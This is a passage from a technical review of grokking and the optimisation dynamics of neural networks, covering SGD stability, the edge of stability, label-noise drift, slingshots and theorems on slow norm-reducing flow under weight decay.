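Single-sample SGD therefore limits the sum of all the curvatures, whereas gradient descent limits only the largest. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives the same limit and uses it to argue that stable solutions of some models generalise well.

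Mulayoff and Michaeli also show that the threshold never falls as batch size increases. In their tests on one-hidden-layer ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits, the final sharpness almost matched the full-batch limit for batches of 32 or more. For batches of one or two, it was often much lower, but a lower bound on μ matched 2/η over a wide range of step sizes. Because they chose large initial weights and slowly raised the step size to make SGD stop near the threshold, these tests confirm its location but don't show that ordinary training ends there.

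The mean square can grow even when nearly every run converges. Suppose two examples have ηa equal to 1 and 2.5, so their factors are 0 and −1.5. The mean square grows by 12.5% per step, but a run lands exactly on the solution the first time it draws the first example. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) gives the condition for convergence with positive probability, under some regularity assumptions. With one parameter, the average of ln|1 − ηaᵢ| must be negative. This weaker condition can allow step sizes well above the gradient-descent limit, but Mulayoff and Michaeli point out that extensive experiments by others found no such convergence in networks.

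Sampling noise does not affect the delay law in a linear model. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) shows that linearising SGD at a zero-loss point is the same as running SGD on the tangent model. Every batch gradient of that model lies in the fit directions, so each step still multiplies the flat part of θ by exactly 1 − ηλ. Any effect of sampling noise on the slow drift must therefore come from nonlinear terms.

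### The edge of stability

Above the threshold, linear theory predicts exponential divergence. In full-batch training of neural networks, however, the sharpness often rises to 2/η and then hovers there, while the loss fluctuates in the short run but keeps falling in the long run. Researchers call this the edge of stability. In one run from *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022), the sharpness of a network trained on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.02 reached 2/η = 100 after about 2,200 steps and stayed near it.

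They explain this by keeping one more term of the Taylor expansion. Suppose the parameters are displaced by x along u, the unit eigenvector of largest curvature. The gradient is then

∇L(θ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ) + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness. The second term makes x change sign at every step, so its effects nearly cancel over two steps. The third comes from the cubic term of the loss and depends on x², so it always pushes the same way. Since gradient descent subtracts the gradient, the oscillation lowers the sharpness, and the larger the oscillation, the stronger this effect.

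Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In the simplest case, Damian and colleagues obtain

x(t+1) ≈ −(1 + ηy)x(t) and y(t+1) ≈ y(t) + η(α − ½‖∇S‖²x(t)²).

The constant α = −∇L·∇S is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness. When y is positive, the oscillation grows until x² exceeds 2α/‖∇S‖². The sharpness then falls below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks, and ordinary descent raises the sharpness again. Why networks have a positive α is still unexplained.

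The hyperbola example shows the stabilising half of this cycle. With loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² and residual r = w₁w₂ − 1, each step of gradient descent multiplies w₁² − w₂² by exactly 1 − η²r². This factor doesn't depend on the sign of r, so as long as ηr stays small, steps from either side of the hyperbola bring the two weights closer in size and lower the sharpness of the nearby solutions.

In an example with η = 0.5, training starts at (2, 0.55), close to the unstable solution (2, 0.5). Linearising around that solution predicts that the initial residual of 0.1 will grow to about 1.9 after 25 steps. In the true dynamics, the residual peaks at 0.20 around step 11 and shrinks to 0.07 by step 25. The weights settle near (1.86, 0.54), where the sharpness is 3.76, below the limit of 4.

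Damian and colleagues prove that their equations track the loss, the sharpness and the parameters for on the order of 1/(η√α) steps. The proof assumes that α stays positive and that only one eigenvalue reaches the limit. Under these conditions, gradient descent approximately follows a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. They confirmed this on small image networks and a two-layer transformer trained with squared loss. Some other runs, especially with logistic loss, violated their bound on the fourth derivatives and needed a more general version of the equations.

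**Averaging out the oscillation.** Usually several eigenvalues reach the limit together, and the oscillations become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore predict only the average path. With one oscillating direction, averaging the expansion above removes the term in x and leaves

dθ/dt = −∇L − ½σ²∇S,

where σ² is the average of x². While descent keeps pushing the sharpness upwards, only σ² = 2α/‖∇S‖² holds it at 2/η, so the equation has no free constant. It amounts to removing from −∇L the part that would change the sharpness. For several directions, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ², and similar conditions determine it. Cohen and colleagues call the resulting path the central flow.

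They compared the central flow with real training for six architectures: two convolutional networks, a vision transformer, a sequence transformer, an LSTM and a Mamba model. The tasks were a subset of CIFAR-10 and a synthetic sorting problem, with both squared loss and cross-entropy. The central flow generally stayed close to the actual parameters over long runs, while gradient flow, which ignores the oscillation, drifted away. The central flow also predicted the smoothed training loss and the size of the oscillation in each direction. Results were similar for RMSProp, an adaptive optimiser like Adam but without momentum.

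The test is demanding because the flow has to match the path of the parameters as well as a single rate. The derivation is heuristic and covers only full-batch training without momentum. The flow is less accurate with very large steps, ReLU units or large loss spikes, and often with cross-entropy. Simulating it requires calculating third derivatives repeatedly along the path, which limits it to small networks. A forecast from a Jacobian measured once doesn't use new derivatives along the path.

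Cohen and colleagues' equation suggests when the edge of stability would alter the slow drift in grokking, although they did not test this case. Their derivation applies to any smooth loss, so weight decay can be included by adding ½λV to the loss. If the drift along the zero-loss set would push the sharpness past the limit, the oscillation opposes it with a force also of order λ. The step size then affects the path of the drift as well as its speed, and the delay need not be proportional to 1/(ηλ). If the drift lowers the sharpness, as on the hyperbola, training moves away from the edge.

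### Drift caused by noisy labels

Linear theory can fail in a second way, even when the steps are far below the stability limit. Suppose that at each step SGD randomly replaces the label y of the chosen example with y + δ or y − δ. The gradients no longer vanish on the zero-loss set, so the parameters jitter around it. In the linearised equations, this jitter averages to zero and stays within the fit directions. Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that even under more general noise that reaches the flat directions, linearised SGD without weight decay performs only a random walk there, with no preferred direction.

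In the full equations, however, the jitter produces a steady drift. The jitter's variance is of order η, and the second-order term of the gradient depends on the square of the jitter, so that term's average is also of order η. Each step multiplies the gradient by η, so the drift is of order η² per step. The loss has no restoring force along the zero-loss set, so the drift accumulates, and after about 1/η² steps the parameters have moved a distance that doesn't shrink with η.

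Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, prove this in the limit of small η. With time τ equal to η² times the number of steps, the parameters follow

dθ/dτ = −(δ²/4) P∇Tr H,

where P projects onto the current flat directions. Label noise thus moves the parameters along the zero-loss set towards a smaller sum of curvatures. The theorem requires the set to be a smooth surface on which the Hessian has constant rank. Li and colleagues credit Blanc and three co-authors with discovering the effect in 2020, in a proof that covered only about η^(−1.6) steps. Over that period the movement still vanishes as η goes to zero.

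On the hyperbola, Tr H equals V, and the equation makes w₁² − w₂² decay by a factor of about 1 − η²δ² per step. The exact update rule gives the same result to leading order, since the noisy residual's mean square is about δ². With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, w₁² − w₂² takes about 40,000 steps to fall by a factor of e, while the distance from the hyperbola near (2, 0.5) relaxes in about 24 steps.

In this example, label noise has the same average effect as weight decay of strength ηδ²/2, here 0.00125. Halving the step size η doubles the time weight decay needs but quadruples the time label noise needs, so an experiment that varies η can tell them apart.

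Li and colleagues also prove that this drift can turn a fit that generalises poorly into one that generalises well. In their model, each coefficient of a linear rule is a difference of squares, uⱼ² − vⱼ², and only κ of the d true coefficients are nonzero. With a small enough step size, SGD with label noise recovers the rule from about κ ln d examples, from almost any starting point. Gradient descent from very large initial parameters behaves like a tangent model and needs about d examples. When all inputs are ±1, Tr H equals 4V, so the noise again pushes in the same direction as weight decay and produces delayed generalisation without it.

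This mechanism relies on fresh label noise, because sampling noise with clean labels disappears at an exact fit. Weight decay prevents an exact fit and leaves residuals of order λ, so by the same reasoning sampling noise would cause a drift of order η²λ² per step. For small λ, this is negligible compared with weight decay's own drift, of order ηλ. With squared loss and clean labels, the mechanism is therefore unlikely to set the grokking delay.

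### Slingshots

Adaptive optimisers can become unstable very late in training. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) repeated Power and colleagues' division run with Adam and no weight decay, and saw a similar delay. During the delay, the norm of the last layer's weights grew quickly, levelled off during a spike in the training loss, and then grew again. They call each cycle a slingshot. The network's internal features hardly changed while the norm grew but changed rapidly at the spikes.

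Linear stability may explain the slingshots. Near a minimum, the gradients become much smaller than Adam's constant ε, so ignoring momentum, Adam acts like gradient descent with step size η/ε. The stability limit on the curvature is then 2ε/η instead of 2/η. With η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, that is 0.00002 instead of 2,000. Thilak and colleagues suggest that the growing weights eventually make the curvature too high, and the parameters jump to another region. In their experiments, the curvature along the update direction peaked at the spikes, and increasing ε removed the slingshots. They saw no slingshots with SGD, with or without momentum, but they say they have no satisfactory theory of the effect.

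Their main evidence that slingshots matter for grokking also comes from varying ε. Without weight decay, only runs with slingshots grokked. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the network showed neither slingshots nor grokking, even after 500,000 steps. But a larger ε also slows all late learning. With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶, a parameter moves by only 0.09η per step when ε is 10⁻⁵, compared with almost η at the usual ε. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the instability from that of smaller steps.

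Other results show that slingshots are not necessary for generalisation. When Thilak and colleagues added weight decay to the same task, the network generalised about as well and much sooner, with no clear slingshots. Normalising the last layer's weights and inputs also gave stable training and similar generalisation. They conclude that preventing runaway growth of the weights may matter most. This agrees with Prieto and colleagues' finding that removing the gradient component along θ produced early generalisation without weight decay.

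Late spikes do not always improve test accuracy. The rounding spike in Barron and colleagues' run without weight decay lowered it. In Thilak and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the best test accuracy usually came after slingshots began, but with some settings it came before. Testing whether slingshots can cause grokking would require suppressing the instability while keeping the late steps equally large.

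## Nonlinear analysis of motion along the zero-loss set

A forecast from a single Jacobian goes wrong once the flat directions have turned. The remedy is to work out the flat directions again at every point of the path. At a zero-loss point θ, let P(θ) be the matrix that projects onto the flat directions there. The equation dθ/dt = −λθ_flat from the linear analysis then becomes

dθ/dt = −λP(θ)θ.

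The split into fit and flat parts now depends on θ. The squared norm V falls fastest in the direction −θ, so the parameters move in whichever direction reduces V fastest while keeping the training loss at zero. This is a Riemannian gradient flow, which is gradient descent in continuous time on a curved surface.

The network f = w₁w₂ with label 1 shows how it works. Its zero-loss set is a hyperbola, the flat direction at (w₁, w₂) is (w₁, −w₂), and the equation becomes

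dw₁/dt = −λw₁(w₁⁴ − 1)/(w₁⁴ + 1).

Starting from (2, 0.5), w₁ falls towards 1 and w₂ = 1/w₁ rises to meet it.

### The limit theorem

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that training really does follow this equation when λ is small enough. They consider gradient flow from a fixed starting point θ₀ and make three assumptions:

- The loss has three continuous derivatives, the third is locally Lipschitz, and the loss belongs to a broad class of well-behaved functions that includes polynomials, exponentials and logarithms.
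- Without weight decay, the parameters stay bounded. Together with the first assumption, this means that they converge to a limit point.
- The stationary points connected to that limit form a smooth surface that satisfies the Morse–Bott condition, and the positive curvatures on it stay above some fixed value.

Write Φ(θ) for the point where training without weight decay would end if it started from θ. The theorem describes two phases. Over any fixed stretch of ordinary time, the path with weight decay approaches the path without it as λ goes to zero, so it heads for Φ(θ₀). To see the second phase, one has to speed up the clock and measure time as τ = λt. Over any interval of τ that starts after zero, the path then converges to the solution of

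dθ/dτ = −P(θ)θ, starting from Φ(θ₀).

The interval has to exclude τ = 0 because the whole first phase shrinks to that instant.

In the fast clock, the training equation is dθ/dτ = −θ − (1/λ)∇L(θ), and its last term blows up as λ shrinks unless θ is very close to the surface. Boursier and colleagues get rid of this term by following Φ(θ) instead of θ. Moving a starting point along its own gradient path doesn't change where the path ends, so the derivative of Φ in the direction of ∇L is zero. By the chain rule,

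dΦ(θ)/dτ = −DΦ(θ)θ,

where DΦ is the matrix of derivatives of Φ. On the surface, an earlier result by Li and colleagues gives DΦ(θ) = P(θ), which is the equation we want.

It remains to show that the parameters stay close to Φ(θ) and that the slow phase begins near Φ(θ₀). The parameters stay close because the positive curvatures pull them back to the surface much faster than weight decay moves them off it. The slow phase begins near Φ(θ₀) if we start it at a time of order ln(1/λ), measured in ordinary time, which is late enough for the first phase to converge but too early for weight decay to have much effect. Grönwall's inequality then bounds how far the two solutions can drift apart over a fixed range of τ.

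The theorem also implies that, as λ goes to zero, the endpoints of training can accumulate only at stationary points of the norm on the surface, where θ has no component tangent to the surface. If the slow path converges to a strict local minimum of the norm, training with small λ ends near that minimum. But a minimum need not be strict. In a model that multiplies two matrices, UVᵀ, rotating U and V together changes neither the product nor the norm, so the minima form continuous families.

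The theorem implies that the time to reach a given point on the slow path scales as 1/λ. Forecasting the number of steps at a particular λ would also require solving the slow flow and knowing where along it the network starts to generalise. The theorem doesn't involve test loss, as Boursier and colleagues acknowledge, and they rely on the observation that solutions with smaller norms often generalise better. In the earlier two-weight example with the rule 2x₂, however, weight decay made predictions worse.

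### Filling in a matrix

In their main experiment, a smaller norm does help. They generated a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, so its rows are all combinations of three patterns, and revealed half of its entries. The model was the product of one 20 × 10 matrix and the transpose of another, both with standard normal starting values, trained with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001. For such a model to produce a given matrix, the squared norm V must be at least twice the sum of that matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its patterns. Shrinking V therefore favours matrices with few patterns.

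The training loss was close to zero after roughly 100 steps, but the product had large singular values and the hidden entries were wrong. From around step 10,000, all singular values except three began to shrink towards zero, and the remaining three approached their true values. By about a million steps, the model had recovered the matrix. The theorem's unit of time, 1/λ, corresponds to 100,000 steps here.

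The slow flow describes these results well, but the theorem doesn't cover the low-rank solution where they end. There are 200 observed entries, and when the product has rank 10, all 200 rows of the Jacobian can be independent. When U and V have rank 3, small changes to them can alter the product in only 3 × (20 + 20 − 3) = 111 independent ways. At least 89 fit directions must therefore lose their curvature on the way to the correct answer, so the Morse–Bott condition fails where the network generalises. Boursier and colleagues note that low-rank endpoints can be singular, and they leave convergence to them as an open question. Their proof that the rest of the set is smooth also assumes factors with 40 columns instead of 10.

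In a second experiment, they trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on ten points from a curve that is a sum of three ReLUs. The initial weights had variance 4, and λ was again 0.001. By time 1 (steps multiplied by η), the network fitted the points but generalised poorly. The norm began to fall around time 1,000, and by time 100,000 the function had only a few kinks and a much lower test loss. ReLU networks aren't smooth, so this is evidence that the mechanism also operates where the theorem's assumptions don't hold.

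A third experiment trained a network whose output was a combination of 61 waves, with each coefficient the product of two parameters. There were 12 training points, and the target combined only three of the waves. The network ended at this sparse target, as the link between weight decay and the ℓ₁ norm suggests. Boursier and colleagues add that much smaller initial weights would lead to the same solution without weight decay, but more slowly.

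### Why the gradient stops steering

Musat arrived at the same picture independently and proved a result about the gradient itself. Let φ be the zero-loss point nearest to θ, and v any direction tangent to the zero-loss set at φ. In a bounded region that contains these nearest points and no singular ones, there is a constant C such that

|cos(angle between v and ∇L(θ))| < C × (distance from θ to the zero-loss set).

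The proof expands the gradient around φ as Hx plus terms of order ‖x‖², where x = θ − φ. Since Hv = 0, Hx has no component along v, so the gradient's component along v is at most of order ‖x‖². Hx has length of order ‖x‖, because x is perpendicular to the set and the curvature is positive in every perpendicular direction. The component along v is therefore smaller than the whole gradient by a factor of order ‖x‖.

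When the gradient and weight decay balance after memorisation, the gradient and the distance to the zero-loss set are both of order λ. The gradient's component along the set is therefore of order λ², while weight decay's is of order λ. The ratio of the first component to the second vanishes with λ, unlike the corresponding ratio for a fixed Jacobian. A nearly perpendicular gradient alone would not guarantee this, because weight decay is small too.

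Musat also shows that the parameters stay near the set. Gradient flow never increases L + ½λV, so if a run starts at zero loss, L stays below ½λ times the initial value of V. These results establish the direction of motion at each moment, but showing that the errors don't build up over a time of 1/λ still requires the argument about Φ.

**The first layer alone.** In modular addition, the interesting changes happen in the first layer, which places the number symbols on circles. Musat isolates this layer by assuming that the second layer is always the best one for the current first layer. For a two-layer network with squared loss, finding the best second layer is ridge regression on the hidden activations H. If there are more hidden units than examples and λ is very small, the first layer W₁ then descends the function

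R(W₁) = ½λ[‖W₁‖² + tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y)],

where Y contains the labels and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The second term in the brackets is the squared norm of the smallest output layer that fits the data. The first layer therefore moves towards features from which small output weights can produce the labels. Changing λ changes only the speed.

Musat simulated this equation for addition modulo 37 with 512 ReLU units and 70% of the pairs, from five random starts. The training loss was zero throughout by construction. Test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps (0.5/λ) and was perfect by about step 2,000 (2/λ). In the run Musat analysed in detail, the symbols ended up on circles of different frequencies, which lay in perpendicular planes and relied on largely different hidden units. Shrinking the norm at zero loss is therefore enough to produce both the delay and the features,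 at least in this approximation.

The timing is less reliable. The second layer fits the labels quickly, but any excess norm in its flat directions decays only at rate λ, no faster than the first layer changes. For f = w₁w₂ with label 1, Musat's approximation gives dw₁/dt = −λ(w₁ − 1/w₁³), which is faster than the true slow flow by a factor of 1 + 1/w₁⁴. The speed is 6% too high at w₁ = 2, twice the true value near the endpoint w₁ = 1, and 17 times the true value at w₁ = 0.5. The endpoint is correct in each case. Musat doesn't compare the simulated delay with that of a normally trained network, so the size of the error there is unknown.

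### Large initial weights and a sharp transition

The analysis so far takes λ to zero with a fixed starting point. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) also makes the initial weights large, starting from a fixed vector multiplied by α and letting λ shrink as a power of 1/α. The networks are smooth and output zero at the start, and multiplying all their parameters by a multiplies their outputs by aᴰ.

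When the weights are large, a very small change in the direction of the parameter vector changes the outputs a lot. The network can therefore fit its data with almost no change in the vector's direction, and the vector's length then shrinks as αe^(−λt). During this time the network makes the same predictions as a tangent model at initialisation. This differs from ordinary lazy training, in which the parameters hardly move. At about t = ln(α)/λ, the length falls to order 1, and the features have to change because a small change in direction is no longer enough to fit the data.

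For any c between 0 and 1, Lyu and colleagues prove that the network still matches the kernel solution at time (1 − c)ln(α)/λ when α is large. At some moment before (1 + c)ln(α)/λ, it is close to a stationary point of the norm among fitted networks, or of the corresponding margin problem in classification. The transition therefore takes up a vanishing share of the delay, which in steps is about

ln(α)/(ηλ).

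This agrees with the norm law of Truong and colleagues. If V falls from order α² to order 1, then ln(V_mem/V⋆)/(2ηλ) gives the same leading term. In this limit, the norm law is a theorem and needs no fitted κ.

The formula is at best a rough guide when α is only 10. Lyu and colleagues trained a matrix model on 5% of a 97 × 97 multiplication table, with α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. The model fitted the known entries in about ten steps, but its test loss fell sharply only after about a million, whereas the formula gives 230,000. In a ReLU network learning addition modulo 97, raising α from 1 to 100 delayed generalisation, as the theory predicts, although ReLU violates the smoothness assumption.

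They also prove a result about test error in matrix completion. When the initialisation is proportional to the identity, the early solution has zero in every unobserved entry. If a little noise is added to the initialisation and enough entries are observed (of order d ln²d for a d × d matrix of fixed low rank), gradient flow eventually recovers the whole matrix, up to an error that vanishes with λ. They don't bound how long this takes. Xu and colleagues write that no earlier explanation gave a rigorous end-to-end result, which seems to understate this work a little.

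The same theory predicts that late training can reduce test accuracy. Lyu and colleagues built a classification task on which the kernel solution generalises well and the small-norm solution poorly. Their network reached 100% test accuracy, then fell to nearly 50% as training continued, which they call misgrokking.

### Slow feature learning without weight decay

Boursier and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues had already reported an apparent counterexample. They trained a two-layer network on a polynomial target with squared loss, plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and its test loss fell long after its training loss had become low.

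They explain grokking as a late shift from the initial kernel to feature learning. They predict a delay when that kernel is poorly aligned with the target, the network starts out lazy, and there is enough data to generalise eventually but not so much that test loss follows training loss throughout training. They can control how lazy the network is at the start by multiplying its output by a constant, which changes how far the parameters must move to fit the data. Changing this constant also induced or removed grokking on handwritten digits and modular addition.

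The two positions can be reconciled. Without weight decay, only the residuals drive the parameters, and the residuals are zero at zero loss, so all feature learning must happen while some training error remains. Boursier and colleagues are therefore right about gradient flow that has reached the zero-loss set, but "fitting the training data" can also mean reaching a low loss or predicting the correct labels.

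*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) solves a model in which this difference is explicit. The labels are ±1. One input feature equals ε times the label, so it is weak but perfectly reliable, and the other d features are pure noise. The model multiplies the reliable feature by uv and adds a weighted sum of the noise features. The training loss is half the mean squared error over n examples.

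Write s = εuv for the contribution of the reliable feature, which should end at 1, and start with u = v. If n is larger than d, the noise weights settle first, on whatever part of the labels they can fit. Without weight decay, s then grows slowly:

ds/dt ≈ 2ε(1 − d/n)s(1 − s).

This is the equation for logistic growth, so s stays small for a long time before it takes off.

One of Gning and Dohmatob's settings has 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01. If s starts at 0.001, then once the noise weights have settled, the model gets about 99.9% of the training labels right but performs at chance on new inputs. Test accuracy reaches 95% when s has grown to 0.83, at about time 4,250. The mean squared training error stays near 0.1 until s starts growing quickly, so the model fits the labels well before it minimises the loss. In their simulations, whenever the model reached 95% test accuracy,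 the time it took agreed with the theory. None of this requires weight decay, and in this setting a λ above roughly 0.00017 would keep test accuracy below 95% permanently.

When there are more noise features than examples, the noise can fit the labels exactly. The loss then reaches zero and, without weight decay, s stops growing while it is still tiny. Boursier and colleagues have this situation in mind. Adding weight decay doesn't help either. With ε = 0.01 and twice as many noise features as examples, fitting the labels requires a V of 200 through the reliable feature but only about 1 through the noise. Minimising the norm therefore leads to the noise solution, and test accuracy ends at 50%.

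### Which features form, and when

With weight decay, small residuals persist and can keep changing the features. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) derives what hidden units learn from these residuals. In a wide two-layer network, the output layer first fits the labels using random hidden features. The gradient that then reaches the hidden layer is proportional to the weight decay coefficient λ when λ is small. On addition modulo 71, with 2,048 hidden units and 40% of the pairs used for training, networks grokked with λ = 0.0002 but not with λ = 0.

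To leading order, the gradient for each hidden unit depends only on that unit's own weights. Each unit therefore climbs its own energy function,

E(w) = ½‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²,

where X holds the inputs, Y the centred labels and σ is the activation function. The energy is large when the unit's activation is strongly related to the labels. For modular addition with an odd modulus M, a quadratic activation, weights of fixed length and all M² pairs, Tian proves that every local maximum is a wave of a single frequency. A random sample of order M ln M pairs is enough to preserve these maxima. In experiments, the boundary between memorisation and generalisation moved with M as this predicts.

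This helps explain the sensitivity to data that Power and colleagues observed, which the decay of fixed flat directions could not explain. With too little data, the maxima that generalise can disappear, and units climb towards maxima that memorise instead. The theorem locates a threshold but doesn't show how the delay grows near it. Tian also proves that similar units later push each other apart, and that once the network has learned some frequencies, the gradient favours those it hasn't learned.

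Tian also suggests an explanation for the runs of Kumar and colleagues. Plain SGD may take longer than Adam to fit the output layer, so the hidden units receive a useful gradient for longer even without weight decay. This fits the argument about residuals above, but Tian doesn't test it.

Pracher and colleagues estimate when features form, by following the kernel's strength Λ along one task-relevant wave. They assume that the residual raises Λ at a constant rate a per unit of residual, and that other waves don't interfere. If y is the size of the labels' component along the wave, their equation simplifies for small λ to

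d(Λ²)/dt = 4λ(ay − Λ²).

Growing from Λ₀ to the strength Λ_g at which the network generalises then takes

(1/(4ηλ)) ln[(ay − Λ₀²)/(ay − Λ_g²)]

steps. This formula accounts for the 1/(ηλ) scaling in their grid of small networks. If Λ_g is close to the largest strength the wave can reach, the delay becomes very long, and stronger weight decay can put Λ_g out of reach altogether. The equation is not yet a way to forecast a run, because Pracher and colleagues fitted its constants to the boundary between runs that had grokked and runs that hadn't. A grid of 42 × 45 transformers showed the same dependence on ηλ, even though transformers lack the exact scaling property behind the derivation.

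### Where the proofs stop

The limit theorem does not cover classification with cross-entropy and separable data, because the solutions lie at infinity. The slow phase therefore has no starting point Φ(θ₀), and the curvature has no positive lower bound, which the proof requires. Lyu and colleagues avoid both problems by tracking the direction of the parameter vector and using an exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy at large margins. Their result requires large initial weights and guarantees only that the direction comes close to a stationary point of the margin problem at some time during training. That point may not be the best one, and the direction may not stay near it.

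At singular points, where a fit direction loses its curvature, the fast and slow motions no longer separate and Φ may not be smooth. Boursier and colleagues' theorem applies up to any time before the slow path reaches such a point, but does not cover the arrival itself. This matters because sparse and low-rank solutions, which people hope weight decay will find, are often singular.

For a fixed λ, the proof contains explicit bounds, but they are too loose to use. The proof switches from the fast phase to the slow phase at time ln(1/λ)/(2c), where c is at least as large as the largest curvature. At that time, a fraction of about λ^(h/(2c)) of the displacement along a fit direction of curvature h remains. With λ = 0.001 and h = c/100, that is 97%, so the slow phase would start before the network had fitted its data. The theorem still holds because this fraction goes to zero as λ does. A useful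 error bound would have to treat directions of different curvature separately.

Finite steps cause a different difficulty, because Musat and Boursier et al. both use the fact that gradient flow never increases the regularised loss. Gradient descent can increase it, and does so repeatedly at the edge of stability. Gradient descent may also end its fast phase at a different solution from gradient flow. If all the solutions along the slow path are well within the stability limit, it seems possible to prove a discrete version of the theorem, but neither paper does so.

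The central step of the proof fails for adaptive optimisers. The large term (1/λ)∇L disappears because moving along the gradient leaves Φ unchanged. Adam moves along a rescaled gradient, which can change Φ, so the term stays in the equation. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) proves a weaker result for AdamW, Muon and Lion. If gradients are bounded, V shrinks by a fixed fraction per step, apart from a bounded amount of growth. This bounds V in the long run but doesn't determine which weights shrink, so it can't replace the equation for the path.

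In principle, the slow flow determines when each feature forms, but nobody has solved it for a network with realistic features. The solvable models reduce the problem to one or two numbers, either because they contain a single product of weights or because they follow a single wave. For other models, one has to recompute the flat directions along the whole path, which has little advantage over simply training the network.

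If the parameters converge, so do the outputs on every new input, but predicting the jump in accuracy also requires knowing how the margins on unseen examples are distributed and how they move. Gning and Dohmatob can calculate this because their noise is Gaussian. Pracher and colleagues show that accuracy jumps if the predictions on many held-out examples change at similar values of Λ, but they take the distribution of those values from trained networks. Lyu and colleagues prove that the transition is sharp only relative to the delay. For a given α, their theorem does not bound the number of steps the transition takes.
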